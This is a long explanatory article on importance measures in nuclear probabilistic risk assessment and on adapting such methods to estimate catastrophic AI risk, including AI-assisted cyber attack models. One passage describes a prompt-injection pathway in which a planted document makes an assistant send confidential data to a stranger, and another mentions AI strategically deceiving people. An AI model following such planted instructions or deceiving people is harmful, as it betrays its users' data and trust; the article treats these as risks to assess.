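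The method groups similar accident sequences into families called licensing basis events. The analyst plots each event on a graph by its estimated frequency and its estimated radiation dose at the site boundary. A curve on the same graph, the frequency-consequence target, shows the highest acceptable frequency for each dose. This limit decreases as the dose increases.

A component is significant if the plant needs it to keep every event within the target curve. The analyst assumes that the component has failed and checks whether any event crosses the curve, using the 95th percentiles of both frequency and dose. NuScale's method instead compares mean values with a cut-off that includes an allowance for uncertainty. Percentiles have the advantage of giving poorly understood events a wider margin than well understood ones.

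This first test covers one family of accidents at a time, so it could miss a component that contributes a little to many of them. A second test therefore uses three measures of the whole plant's total risk. A component is significant if any of these totals exceeds 1% of its limit when the component has failed.

| Measure of the whole plant's risk | Limit per year | 1% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
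| Frequency of a dose above 100 millirem at the site boundary | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average individual risk of early death within 1 mile of the boundary | 5×10⁻⁷ | 5×10⁻⁹ |
| Average individual risk of fatal cancer within 10 miles of the boundary | 2×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁸ |

The cut-off in the second test is a percentage of a fixed limit, not of the plant's own base risk, so it is the same number at every plant. In that respect the test is absolute, like NuScale's, although Lin calls it relative because it uses a percentage.

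### When every component exceeds the cut-off

Lin considers the first test reasonable but objects to the second because it compares the risk of the entire plant without the component to 1% of the limit, a threshold suited to the contribution of a single component. A plant's risk might exceed 1% of the limit before anything has failed, and the test would then give no information about the component.

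This example uses two invented plants, two components and the measure for early deaths. Failure of the minor component adds 10⁻¹¹ to the annual risk, and failure of the major one adds 2×10⁻⁸. The cut-off is 5×10⁻⁹.

| | Base risk 10⁻¹⁰ | Base risk 6×10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the minor component failed | 1.1×10⁻¹⁰, not significant | 6.01×10⁻⁹, significant |
| Risk with the major component failed | 2.01×10⁻⁸, significant | 2.6×10⁻⁸, significant |

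The second plant is more than eighty times safer than the limit requires, yet its minor component counts as significant. Every other component in the model would too, so the test no longer ranks them. As a small correction, Lin proposes comparing the increase in risk with 1% of the limit. At both plants, the major component would then count as significant because it adds 2×10⁻⁸, but the minor one would not because it adds only 10⁻¹¹.

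NuScale's rule also uses the total risk after a failure. At the original five-component plant, where the base risk is 10⁻⁵, every component would therefore exceed the cut-off of 3×10⁻⁶, even one whose failure changed nothing. NuScale's design avoids this problem because its base risk is about thirty times below the cut-off. The NRC's condition that CDF be about 10⁻⁷ or less thus also keeps the rule from flagging every component. The mismatch that the staff found harmless in 2016 is harmless only while that condition holds.

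The objection depends on how one reads NEI 18-04. In the passage that Lin quotes, the test applies to the "total frequency of all LBEs with failure of the SSC", where LBEs are the licensing basis events and an SSC is a structure, system or component. Lin takes this to mean the plant's risk if the component is assumed to have failed. It could also mean the combined frequency of only those events in which the component fails, calculated with its normal failure probability. That would be the component's own contribution to the risk, a·p, and it would make sense to compare it with 1% of a limit. On this reading, the minor component would not qualify at either plant. The two tests would complement each other much as NuScale's do, since the first would find components whose failure is dangerous and the second would find those that contribute most to the risk.

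Lin would also accept dividing the increase by the plant's base risk, as the traditional RAW does. This would avoid flagging everything at a plant with a higher base risk, but at a very safe plant it would restore the problem that led NuScale to abandon RAW. Subtracting the base risk and comparing the result with a fixed limit avoids both problems.

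## Does a ranking survive large uncertainty in the probabilities?

The importance scores so far were calculated as if every failure probability were known. But an analyst who enters 0.002 for a valve may have records of only a few failures, or only data on similar valves and an expert's opinion. Analysts call this uncertainty about a probability's true value epistemic uncertainty, to distinguish it from the randomness of the failure itself. Every importance measure is a function of these probabilities, so it is uncertain too.

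Reactor analysts usually describe an uncertain probability with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. Its width is given by the error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. An error factor of 10 means a 5% chance that the true value is more than ten times the median, and a 5% chance that it is less than a tenth of it. The long upper tail pulls the mean above the median:

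σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Take two contributors, X and Y, with median contributions of 10⁻⁶ and 3×10⁻⁷ accidents per year. The medians put X first. If the two uncertainties are independent, the probability that X really is larger is

P(X > Y) = Φ( ln(10/3) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Error factor of both | 90% range for X, per year | Probability that X exceeds Y | The same, if X's median were 100 times Y's |
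|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3×10⁻⁷ to 3×10⁻⁶ | 0.90 | Above 0.999 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.62 | 0.88 |

A coin toss would give 0.5, so with an error factor of 100 the ranking is only a weak guide to which contributor is larger. The ranking is much more reliable when the estimates differ a hundredfold. Broad groups can therefore remain valid under uncertainty that would make the order within each group unreliable.

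The error factors can differ. Suppose analysts know X fairly well, with an error factor of 3, and Y badly, with an error factor of 30. X's mean is then about 1.25×10⁻⁶ and Y's about 2.5×10⁻⁶. Y ranks first by mean, but there is a 71% chance that X is larger.

For an owner who can eliminate only one of them, the means are the better guide, because eliminating Y would prevent twice as many accidents on average as eliminating X. But about two-thirds of Y's mean comes from values above its 95th percentile, where there may be no data. If the analyst had chosen an error factor of 15 for Y instead of 30, Y's mean would be 1.16×10⁻⁶ and X would rank first again. Few experts could confidently say which error factor is right.

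### Averaging before or after dividing

An importance measure calculated from mean probabilities can differ from the mean of the measure. Suppose the cut sets without a certain contributor add exactly 10⁻⁶ per year, and those containing it add either 10⁻⁷ or 1.9×10⁻⁶, with equal probability. The contributor's mean contribution is 10⁻⁶, so its FV at the mean is 0.50. But its FV is 0.09 in one case and 0.66 in the other, and the average of these is 0.37. The 0.50 and 0.37 differ because the contribution is also part of the denominator, so a high value raises the total as well as the share.

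Both numbers are correct. Eliminating the contributor would remove half of the expected risk, while 0.37 is the share an analyst should expect to find after learning the true value.

In *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, Borgonovo and Smith propose a version of RAW called epistemic risk achievement worth (ERAW), which is the mean risk with the contributor failed divided by the mean base risk. They prove that ERAW equals ordinary RAW if each uncertain parameter affects only one probability, the parameters are independent, and the analyst calculates RAW from the mean of each probability. These conditions must also hold for the probabilities that apply after the failure.

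The third condition is easy to break by accident. In the paper's example, a system of three parallel components fails with a probability of 0.036. When the failure rates were given wide distributions that preserved the means of the rates but not of the resulting probabilities, the system's mean failure probability fell to 0.012.

Identical components break the first two conditions. Suppose D and E in the five-component plant are valves of the same type. They have the same unknown failure probability, so the frequency of their cut set depends on its square. With a mean of 0.002 and an error factor of 10, the mean of the square is about seven times the square of the mean. The expected frequency of the cut set rises from 4×10⁻⁸ to about 2.8×10⁻⁷ per year, and its share of the expected base risk rises from 0.4% to 2.8%. This increase comes entirely from uncertainty about the shared probability,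 since the calculation includes no common-cause failures. It moves the valves from just below the FV cut-off of 0.005 to well above it.

A failure of D would also be evidence that this type of valve is less reliable than the analyst thought. Updating on that evidence raises E's mean failure probability from 0.002 to about 0.014, and D's ERAW from 2.9 to about 15. Borgonovo and Smith describe this kind of update but note that analysts don't usually make it when they calculate RAW.

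A test of ERAW used a risk model of a NASA lunar mission with 872 basic events and 10,000 sets of sampled probabilities. With independent inputs, RAW and ERAW agreed apart from rounding. When the model allowed for shared parameters, one event's score rose from 10.6 to 15.9.

| Basic events | Number | Effect of shared parameters on rank |
|---|---|---|
| Able to cause the loss alone | 51 | None, all tied for first |
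| No effect on the risk | 479 | None, all have a score of 1 |
| All others | 342 | 322 changed rank, by 13 places on average |

Borgonovo and Smith conclude that the ranking of the most important events is robust. This is true of their model because the structure of the mission guarantees it. If an event can cause the loss by itself, its RAW is 1 divided by the base risk, whatever its own probability. They point out that weight limits leave a spacecraft with little redundancy, whereas a reactor has far more. Their result is less useful for a reactor model in which few events can cause the loss by themselves, because most of the equipment would belong in the last row.

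### How often does one event outrank another?

In 1975 H. E. Lambert suggested drawing failure rates at random and recording how much the importance rankings varied, but nobody published a systematic method for about twenty years. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements* (Borgonovo, 2008) extended this work with a matrix in which each entry is the fraction of random draws where event i scores higher than event j. An entry close to 1 confirms that i ranks above j. The ranking has reversed if the event that ranks higher at the point values scores higher in less than half of the draws.

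He applied the method to a large loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. The model has 44 basic events, each with an error factor of 10, and he used 4,096 draws.

The RAW ranking was fairly stable. The events at the top and bottom kept their places in every draw, and the main uncertainty was in the middle, where one group of events had a 30% chance of overtaking another. The FV ranking was much less stable, and no event's place was certain. The top event had a 46% chance of scoring below one of the events ranked closest to it. One pair narrowly reversed, with the event that had ranked higher coming out ahead in 49% of draws.

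The difference comes from the formulas. The numerator of RAW, a + b, does not contain the event's own probability, p, and the denominator is the same for every event. The numerator of FV is a·p, so uncertainty about p affects the ranking directly. An analyst can therefore often be more confident about which equipment to protect than about which to improve.

Borgonovo also sorted the events into categories, with cut-offs of 0.05 for FV and 10 for RAW. For eight events, the most probable category differed from the one at the point values, and it was always less significant. One event had an FV of 0.062 at the point values but fell below 0.05 in 73% of draws. The long upper tail of the lognormal distribution probably causes these shifts. With an error factor of 10, a lognormal quantity is below its mean about 76% of the time, so a score calculated from means tends to exceed most of the scores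 in the draws. When Borgonovo averaged each measure over all the draws, only two events changed category.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 tells operators to make sure that data uncertainties do not affect the categories. One event in the study would fail that test, because it had a 51% chance of belonging to one category and a 49% chance of belonging to another. In 2009 the NRC first issued separate guidance, later revised, on how operators should understand and address uncertainty in their PRAs.

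### Which uncertainty should analysts reduce first?

Uncertainty importance ranks inputs by their effect on the uncertainty of the result, not on the risk itself. Aven and Nøkland (2010), in *On the use of uncertainty importance measures in reliability and risk analysis*, give as an example the change in the variance of a system's reliability when the analyst ignores the uncertainty about one component. (Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean.)

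In the example with error factors of 3 and 30, Y accounts for about 99.8% of the variance of X + Y. Knowing X exactly would hardly narrow the estimate of the total, even though X is probably the larger contributor, so better data on Y should come first. If analysts knew C's failure probability exactly, its uncertainty importance would be zero, but its RAW would still be about 1,000. Such a component would need careful maintenance but no further study of its failure probability.

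Variance has a drawback as a measure of knowledge, because new information can increase it. If a study finds that an initiating event is five times as frequent as expected, the analyst knows more, but the range of the total risk, in accidents per year, can widen because the higher frequency multiplies the remaining uncertainty.

Other measures compare the whole distribution of the result before and after the analyst fixes one input. The newest, from *Uncertainty Importance Evaluation in Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using Wasserstein Distance* (Narukawa, Guichard and Takata, 2026), uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The square of this distance splits exactly into a shift in the mean and a change in spread and shape. The distinction is useful because a shift in the mean could take a plant past a safety goal,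 while a change in spread only affects confidence in the comparison with that goal.

An earlier measure by Borgonovo uses the area between the two curves, which can't grow further once they no longer overlap. When Narukawa and colleagues moved one normal distribution up to ten standard deviations away from another, the area measure levelled off while their own kept growing almost in proportion to the distance. In another test, they moved 1% of the probability far into the tail, and the split attributed most of the effect to shape. All of these tests used invented distributions, so we don't yet know how useful the measure is for a real reactor model.

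These methods measure the uncertainty importance of inputs such as failure rates, whereas FV and RAW usually apply to components. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards mentioned in 2000 that statisticians had several methods for studying importance at the level of inputs.

All of this assumes that analysts can state a probability distribution for each input. *Uncertainty propagation and importance measure assessment* uses probability distributions only where there are enough data, and possibility distributions elsewhere. A possibility distribution grades values from fully possible to impossible without assigning them probabilities. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) takes a related approach, extending the standard fault-tree algorithms to fuzzy numbers, which describe a quantity by such grades. It lists efficient algorithms for a purely probabilistic treatment as an open problem. Random sampling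 can still be practical, since the calculations for the NASA model took about ten minutes on an ordinary computer.

### A factor that every contributor shares

Some uncertain factors affect every contributor equally. When the initiating event at the five-component plant became a hundred times rarer, Birnbaum importance changed but FV and RAW did not, because the event's frequency cancels out of both. It also cancels out when it is uncertain. If the frequency has a median of 0.01 per year and an error factor of 10, the 90% range is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per year for the base risk and 0.001 to 0.1 per year for C's Birnbaum importance, but C's FV stays at 0.498 and its RAW at 997.

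An analyst can therefore be sure of each hazard's share of the total risk even when the total is very uncertain. This is the best technical argument for using relative measures when the absolute level of risk is in doubt.

The argument is more about scores and cut-offs than about order. The order by Birnbaum importance doesn't change either, since the factor multiplies every component's value. But the factor can move a component across an absolute cut-off. With D out of action, the plant's CDF is 3×10⁻⁶ at the lower end of the range and 3×10⁻⁴ at the upper end, so a cut-off of 10⁻⁵ could put D in either class. The factor of three that NuScale allowed for uncertainty in its cut-offs would not cover an error of this size.

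Partly shared uncertainty also makes the ranking more reliable. When X and Y have error factors of 100, the probability that X is larger is 0.62 if their uncertainties are independent, and 0.83 if a shared factor accounts for 90% of the variance of each logarithm.

The cancellation is exact only if the factor appears once in every cut set. A plant with two initiating events of unknown frequency has two factors, and an error in either changes the shares. A shared failure rate can also appear once in some cut sets and twice in others. If a type of valve fails three times as often as expected, a cut set with one such valve becomes three times as frequent, and a cut set with two, nine times.

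### What the model leaves out

Omitted scenarios have the opposite effect, because they add to the risk instead of multiplying it. Counting the earthquakes originally left out of the safer five-component plant lowered the FV of its components but not their Birnbaum importance, because those accidents did not involve the components. In general, nobody knows whether the missing scenarios involve a given contributor.

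Suppose the total risk in a model is 10⁻⁷ per year, and the model omits another 10⁻⁶ per year. If a contributor has an FV of 0.50 in the model, its cut sets account for 5×10⁻⁸ per year.

| Share of the omitted risk that involves the contributor | True FV | True Birnbaum importance, as a multiple of the model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 9 |
| All | 0.95 | 21 |

If the missing scenarios involve none of the modelled contributors, the order of those contributors stays the same, but every FV falls to one-eleventh of its calculated value. A contributor therefore needs a calculated FV above 0.055 to stay above the usual cut-off of 0.005. A RAW of 12 falls to 2. If the missing scenarios involve the contributor, the absolute measures are wrong too, and dangerously so, because they understate its importance.

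Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, ranks events by how much leaving them out of the model would alter either the base risk or the change in risk that a proposal would cause. The second version of this measure was applied to a proposal to let the cooling-water pumps of a pressurised water reactor stay out of service for 100 hours instead of 25. It identified two common-cause failures, each affecting a pair of pumps, that scored relatively low on FV and RAW, although a model without them greatly underestimated the increase in CDF. FV and RAW describe an event's part in the present risk, which may be a poor guide to its part in a change.

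The method helps an analyst decide which known events a simplified model can safely omit. Zhu also warns that omissions and uncertainty about how to build the model can shift the mean result and reduce confidence in it. An uncertainty range that accounts only for uncertainty in the input values, like the US460's, may therefore miss the true value.

### Can anyone trust a very small estimate?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a published probability of catastrophe is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

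P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the published estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

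Ord and colleagues give some evidence that flaws are common enough to matter. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1% to 2% of the time when they administer drugs. Based on such figures, they consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation. These comparisons are rough, because a risk assessment is checked more than a drug chart and most errors would not hide a catastrophe. But the argument depends only on the chance of a serious flaw being much greater than one in a billion, which is hard to deny.

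The Large Hadron Collider is an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The paper argues that the upper bound on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. At that level, a smaller published probability would not reassure anyone who doubted the physics.

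The same reasoning applies to very safe reactors, though the numbers are less extreme. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a plant's model is badly wrong and its true CDF is 10⁻⁴, about the highest estimate among operating American plants.

| Estimated CDF | CDF after allowing for the flaw | Share that comes from the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.1×10⁻⁵ | 9% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.1×10⁻⁶ | 91% |

At the first plant, the model's ranking still covers most of the risk. At the second, most of the expected risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, and that part has no cut sets to rank. The 1% chance that the model is wrong is an invented figure, but even 0.1% would double the second plant's estimate.

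One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but an estimate close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. They also acknowledge that the correction is small in absolute terms, so it matters only when the stakes are very high. It makes little difference to larger estimates, such as the claimed probabilities of AI disaster, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes as "very far from tiny". If the estimate is 10%, a small chance of error might change it to 10.001%.

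Small estimates can also be worth using. A PRA builds a reactor's CDF of 10⁻⁷ from larger probabilities that engineers can often check against records, although shared causes are harder to rule out. Decisions also can't always wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that, because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement.

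Ord and colleagues still think analysts should study rare events. They recommend checking the theory, the model and the calculations separately, and they value a second argument independent of the first. Suppose a second team analysed the safer reactor by a different method, also with a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws were independent, both analyses would fail together only once in 10,000 cases. The possibility of error would then add 10⁻⁸ to the CDF instead of 10⁻⁶, and the ranking would again describe most of the risk. A second analysis would help much less if both teams used the same failure data and the same list of initiating events, because they could easily make the same mistake.

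## How are catastrophic AI risks estimated and compared today?

AI risk analysts lack the list of parts and failure records that reactor analysts start from, because a neural network does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and the catastrophes that worry people most have not happened. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

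Several groups have adapted PRA to AI anyway, but they estimate different things. Wisakanto and colleagues assign each scenario a risk level. The research organisation SaferAI estimates annual losses, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the probability that a threat crosses a set limit. Developers and lawmakers mostly use simpler tests.

### Scoring scenarios for a report card

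Wisakanto and colleagues' PRA for AI framework starts by classifying the system's "aspects". Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows, such as biochemistry, and affordances are what its surroundings allow, such as internet access. A fourth category, impact domains, covers the people, institutions and ecosystems that could be harmed. Working through the whole list should keep assessors from considering only the risks that are already widely discussed.

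For each aspect or group of aspects, the assessors write risk pathways, which are chains of causal steps from a property of an AI system to a harm in the world. They can work forwards from a capability, as in an event tree, or backwards from a harm, as in a fault tree. In one example, an assistant adds outside documents to its store, and an attacker plants one that contains hidden instructions. The assistant retrieves that document while answering an ordinary question and follows the instructions, sending confidential data to a stranger.

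The assessors then estimate the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, and multiply. In a simple case:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Assessors can use test results as evidence for how likely a step is. For instance, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure partly supports an estimate of how likely an attacker is to do the same. The assessors report likelihood as one of nine levels, most of which span a factor of ten, rather than as a precise probability. They also choose one of six severity levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". A table converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9.

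| Probability over the period assessed | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
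| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The levels roughly follow the expected number of deaths. Level 6 includes both a 1 in 50 chance of killing 700 people (14 expected deaths) and a 1 in 50 million chance of killing 500 million people (10 expected deaths). The risk level is therefore an absolute measure. The scale has a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so it has no level for a scenario as rare as core damage at a plant with a base risk of 10⁻⁹.

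Wisakanto and colleagues set the boundaries between severity levels by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the results. The first boundary is 21, the second is 21 × 34 = 714, and the third is 714 × 55 = 39,270. Each level is wider than the one before, to reflect how harm can cascade through society.

Assessors can also measure severity in money, lost jobs or environmental damage. The money scale is mostly based on $10 million per death, so 700 deaths correspond to $7 billion. The entry for 40,000 deaths is $40 billion, which may be a typo for $400 billion. If so, an assessor who follows the table would rate a $100 billion loss one severity level too high.

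The report card shows the highest risk level of any scenario in each group of aspects, and the highest for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that many harmless scenarios could not dilute a severe one. They also tell assessors to use the highest well-justified estimate if they still disagree after discussing their reasons.

A reactor's CDF, by contrast, is a sum. If one group of aspects has a single scenario at level 6 and another has twenty independent ones, all equally likely and severe, the two groups tie on the report card, although the second is nearly twenty times as likely to produce a catastrophe. Adding up the scenarios could count the same pathway several times, because the categories overlap. A separate table shows how many scenarios have each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could still notice the difference.

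The card can also regroup the scenarios by six kinds of societal breakdown, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or of government. In 2025 the tool was an early version of a spreadsheet that users were beginning to test.

### Raising one aspect at a time

The assessors find scenarios using what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis. They hold all aspects but one fixed and ask what harm would become possible if that one reached the highest level plausible for the system. For a reasoning ability, they might look for the level at which the system could deceive people strategically. For an impact domain such as a society's shared knowledge, they ask how much weaker it would have to become before existing AI could exploit it on a large scale.

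Bottleneck analysis resembles RAW, although Wisakanto and colleagues don't present it this way. Both push one contributor to its extreme and leave the rest of the model unchanged. For a pump, that extreme is certain failure, but for an AI system, assessors have to judge how capable it could plausibly become. Also, analysts calculate RAW from a finished model, whereas bottleneck analysis helps assessors decide what the model should contain. Its results are scenarios with absolute risk levels, so they are closer to conditional risk than to a ratio.

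Changing one aspect at a time can miss dangerous combinations, just as scoring D and E separately in the five-component plant missed a whole line of defence. Assessors who choose a more thorough version of the method therefore also examine pairs of aspects. With 20 aspects there are 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three, which soon makes larger combinations too many to examine them all, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest looking for larger combinations among known or imagined threats. One example combines logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system, which together could allow an attack that no two of them would.

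### Estimating losses from AI-assisted cyber attacks

SaferAI's method covers fewer scenarios in more detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyber attacks, but they have tested it mostly on cyber attacks. The basic equation is

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

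*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The paper measures all harm in dollars for simplicity, although an attack on a power station or hospital could also kill people.

One scenario is ransomware, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand payment. The analysts first divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that every step has to succeed. They then estimated a baseline, the loss if AI gave attackers no useful help. They based it on incident reports, case studies and other sources, many of them two or three years old, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review the result.

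Uplift is the increase over the baseline. The analysts estimated it using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The analysts asked experts how much each factor in the equation would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task. For each answer, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated everything again.

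SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 such estimates per round, which takes weeks or months, so the nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario for small companies. For the other scenarios, SaferAI used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told it to answer as five different experts. A human expert then checked the model's figures for implausible values.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. In each run, it picks one expert and draws a value for every factor from that expert's estimates. Using one expert per run preserves the connection between the estimates. For example, an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect more damage from each.

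### What the nine models showed

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI skill. The first matched the best results they had for October 2025, when AI systems could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. At the second level, AI could reliably solve all the tasks. Estimated losses exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the 2025 level, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. They were significantly higher again with the more capable AI.

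Each uplift was the mean loss with AI divided by the mean baseline loss, reported with an interval covering the middle half of the simulated results. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' mean was above this interval. More than three-quarters of the simulated losses were therefore below the mean, because a minority of very large losses pulled it up.

For the same scenario, the AI estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so in some cases the human estimate of the increase in total loss was more than ten times the AI estimate. The other eight scenarios rely entirely on AI estimates, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that those totals may be too low.

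In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI at the 2025 level appeared to reduce the losses. The AI estimators explained that unreliable tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another cause was the way they stated their uncertainty. For quantities, the analysts calculated the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be as low as $0.5 million or as high as $19.5 million, with a mean of $4 million. If an estimator thinks that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.5 million, but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2.5 million, the modeled mean falls to $1.5 million even though the estimator expected attacks to do more damage.

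Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the results so that experts could see which estimates they disagreed about.

### Ranking the causes of an increase

To rank the factors, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. It averages the effect of adding each contributor over every possible order in which they could be added. Because the factors in this model multiply, the analysts applied the method to the logarithm of the loss, which makes the result simple. If g is a factor's mean with AI divided by its baseline mean, then

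share of factor i = ln(gᵢ) / (|ln g₁| + |ln g₂| + … + |ln gₙ|)

In this invented example, AI doubles the number of attackers, quadruples their probability of success and halves the damage per attack, so the annual loss becomes four times as large.

| Factor | Multiplied by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 2 | 25% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1 | 0% |
| Probability of success | 4 | 50% |
| Damage per attack | 0.5 | −25% |

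Unlike FV, this relative measure gives shares of a change in risk rather than of the total risk. A step that AI doesn't affect scores zero, even if stopping attackers there would prevent every attack. The ranking is useful for finding where AI helps attackers most, but defenders choosing what to protect would also need other information.

No single factor ranked first in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts was never the main driver, which the AI estimators attributed to the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. The most influential attack steps were getting into a network, running malicious code, moving to other computers, gaining higher permissions and doing the final damage. Their order varied widely, and getting into the network was among the most important steps in several scenarios but had a negative share in others.

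SaferAI also looks for bottlenecks, but uses the word for steps that hold back a whole attack. Suppose an attack has three steps with success probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, which gives it a 2% chance of success. An AI that made the first step certain would raise this to only 2.5%, while one that made the third step certain would raise it to 40%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of moving through a large codebase. An attack on large infrastructure was a clear case among the nine cyber models. The AI estimators' assessment was that existing AI could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws), but that an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could.

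A bottleneck can also be defined by cost. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rodriguez and others that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. The study counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources needed for an attack, and measured how much AI reduced its cost. SaferAI prefers to use probability because it may be easier to apply to other kinds of risk.

SaferAI also ranked the factors by uncertainty importance, using Borgonovo's measure of the area between two distributions. All four contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so this ranking does not clearly show which one to study first.

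### Using a network to set a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when a risk has become too high, with phishing as its case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node affects another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

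A small invented network for phishing has one node for whether an AI can write convincing personal emails on a large scale, and another for whether companies' email filters are strong. Both affect the probability that annual losses will exceed a limit set by a regulator.

| | Strong filters | Weak filters |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the ability | 10% | 50% |
| AI lacks the ability | 1% | 10% |

If there is a 40% chance that the AI has the ability and a 70% chance that the filters are strong, the probability of exceeding the limit is 11%. If a test then shows that the AI has the ability, the probability rises to 22%, and a regulator who requires a pause above 20% would have to order one. If further evidence showed that the filters were strong, the probability would fall to 10%, and the pause would no longer be required.

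The main output is this single probability, an absolute measure that the user compares with a threshold to decide on a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. An analyst could also rank the nodes by how much each one changes the probability, though the proposal is not mainly a ranking method. In the example, learning that the filters are weak would raise the probability from 11% to 26%, so weak filters matter slightly more than the AI's ability.

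SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but it fills in only the probabilities needed to calculate the overall chance of a successful attack. These aren't enough to calculate other probabilities, such as the chance that one step succeeds if another has. The Berkeley group puts more effort into the connections between causes, including defences, and less into the details of each attack.

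In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues describe the drawbacks. The tables can grow exponentially, so a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders constantly responding to each other. And experts have little data for estimating the probabilities. They also warn that if two groups model the same scenario with different kinds of diagram, their results become difficult to compare. Murray and Wisakanto are among the paper's co-authors, so the people comparing the methods also developed them.

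### What developers and laws require in 2026

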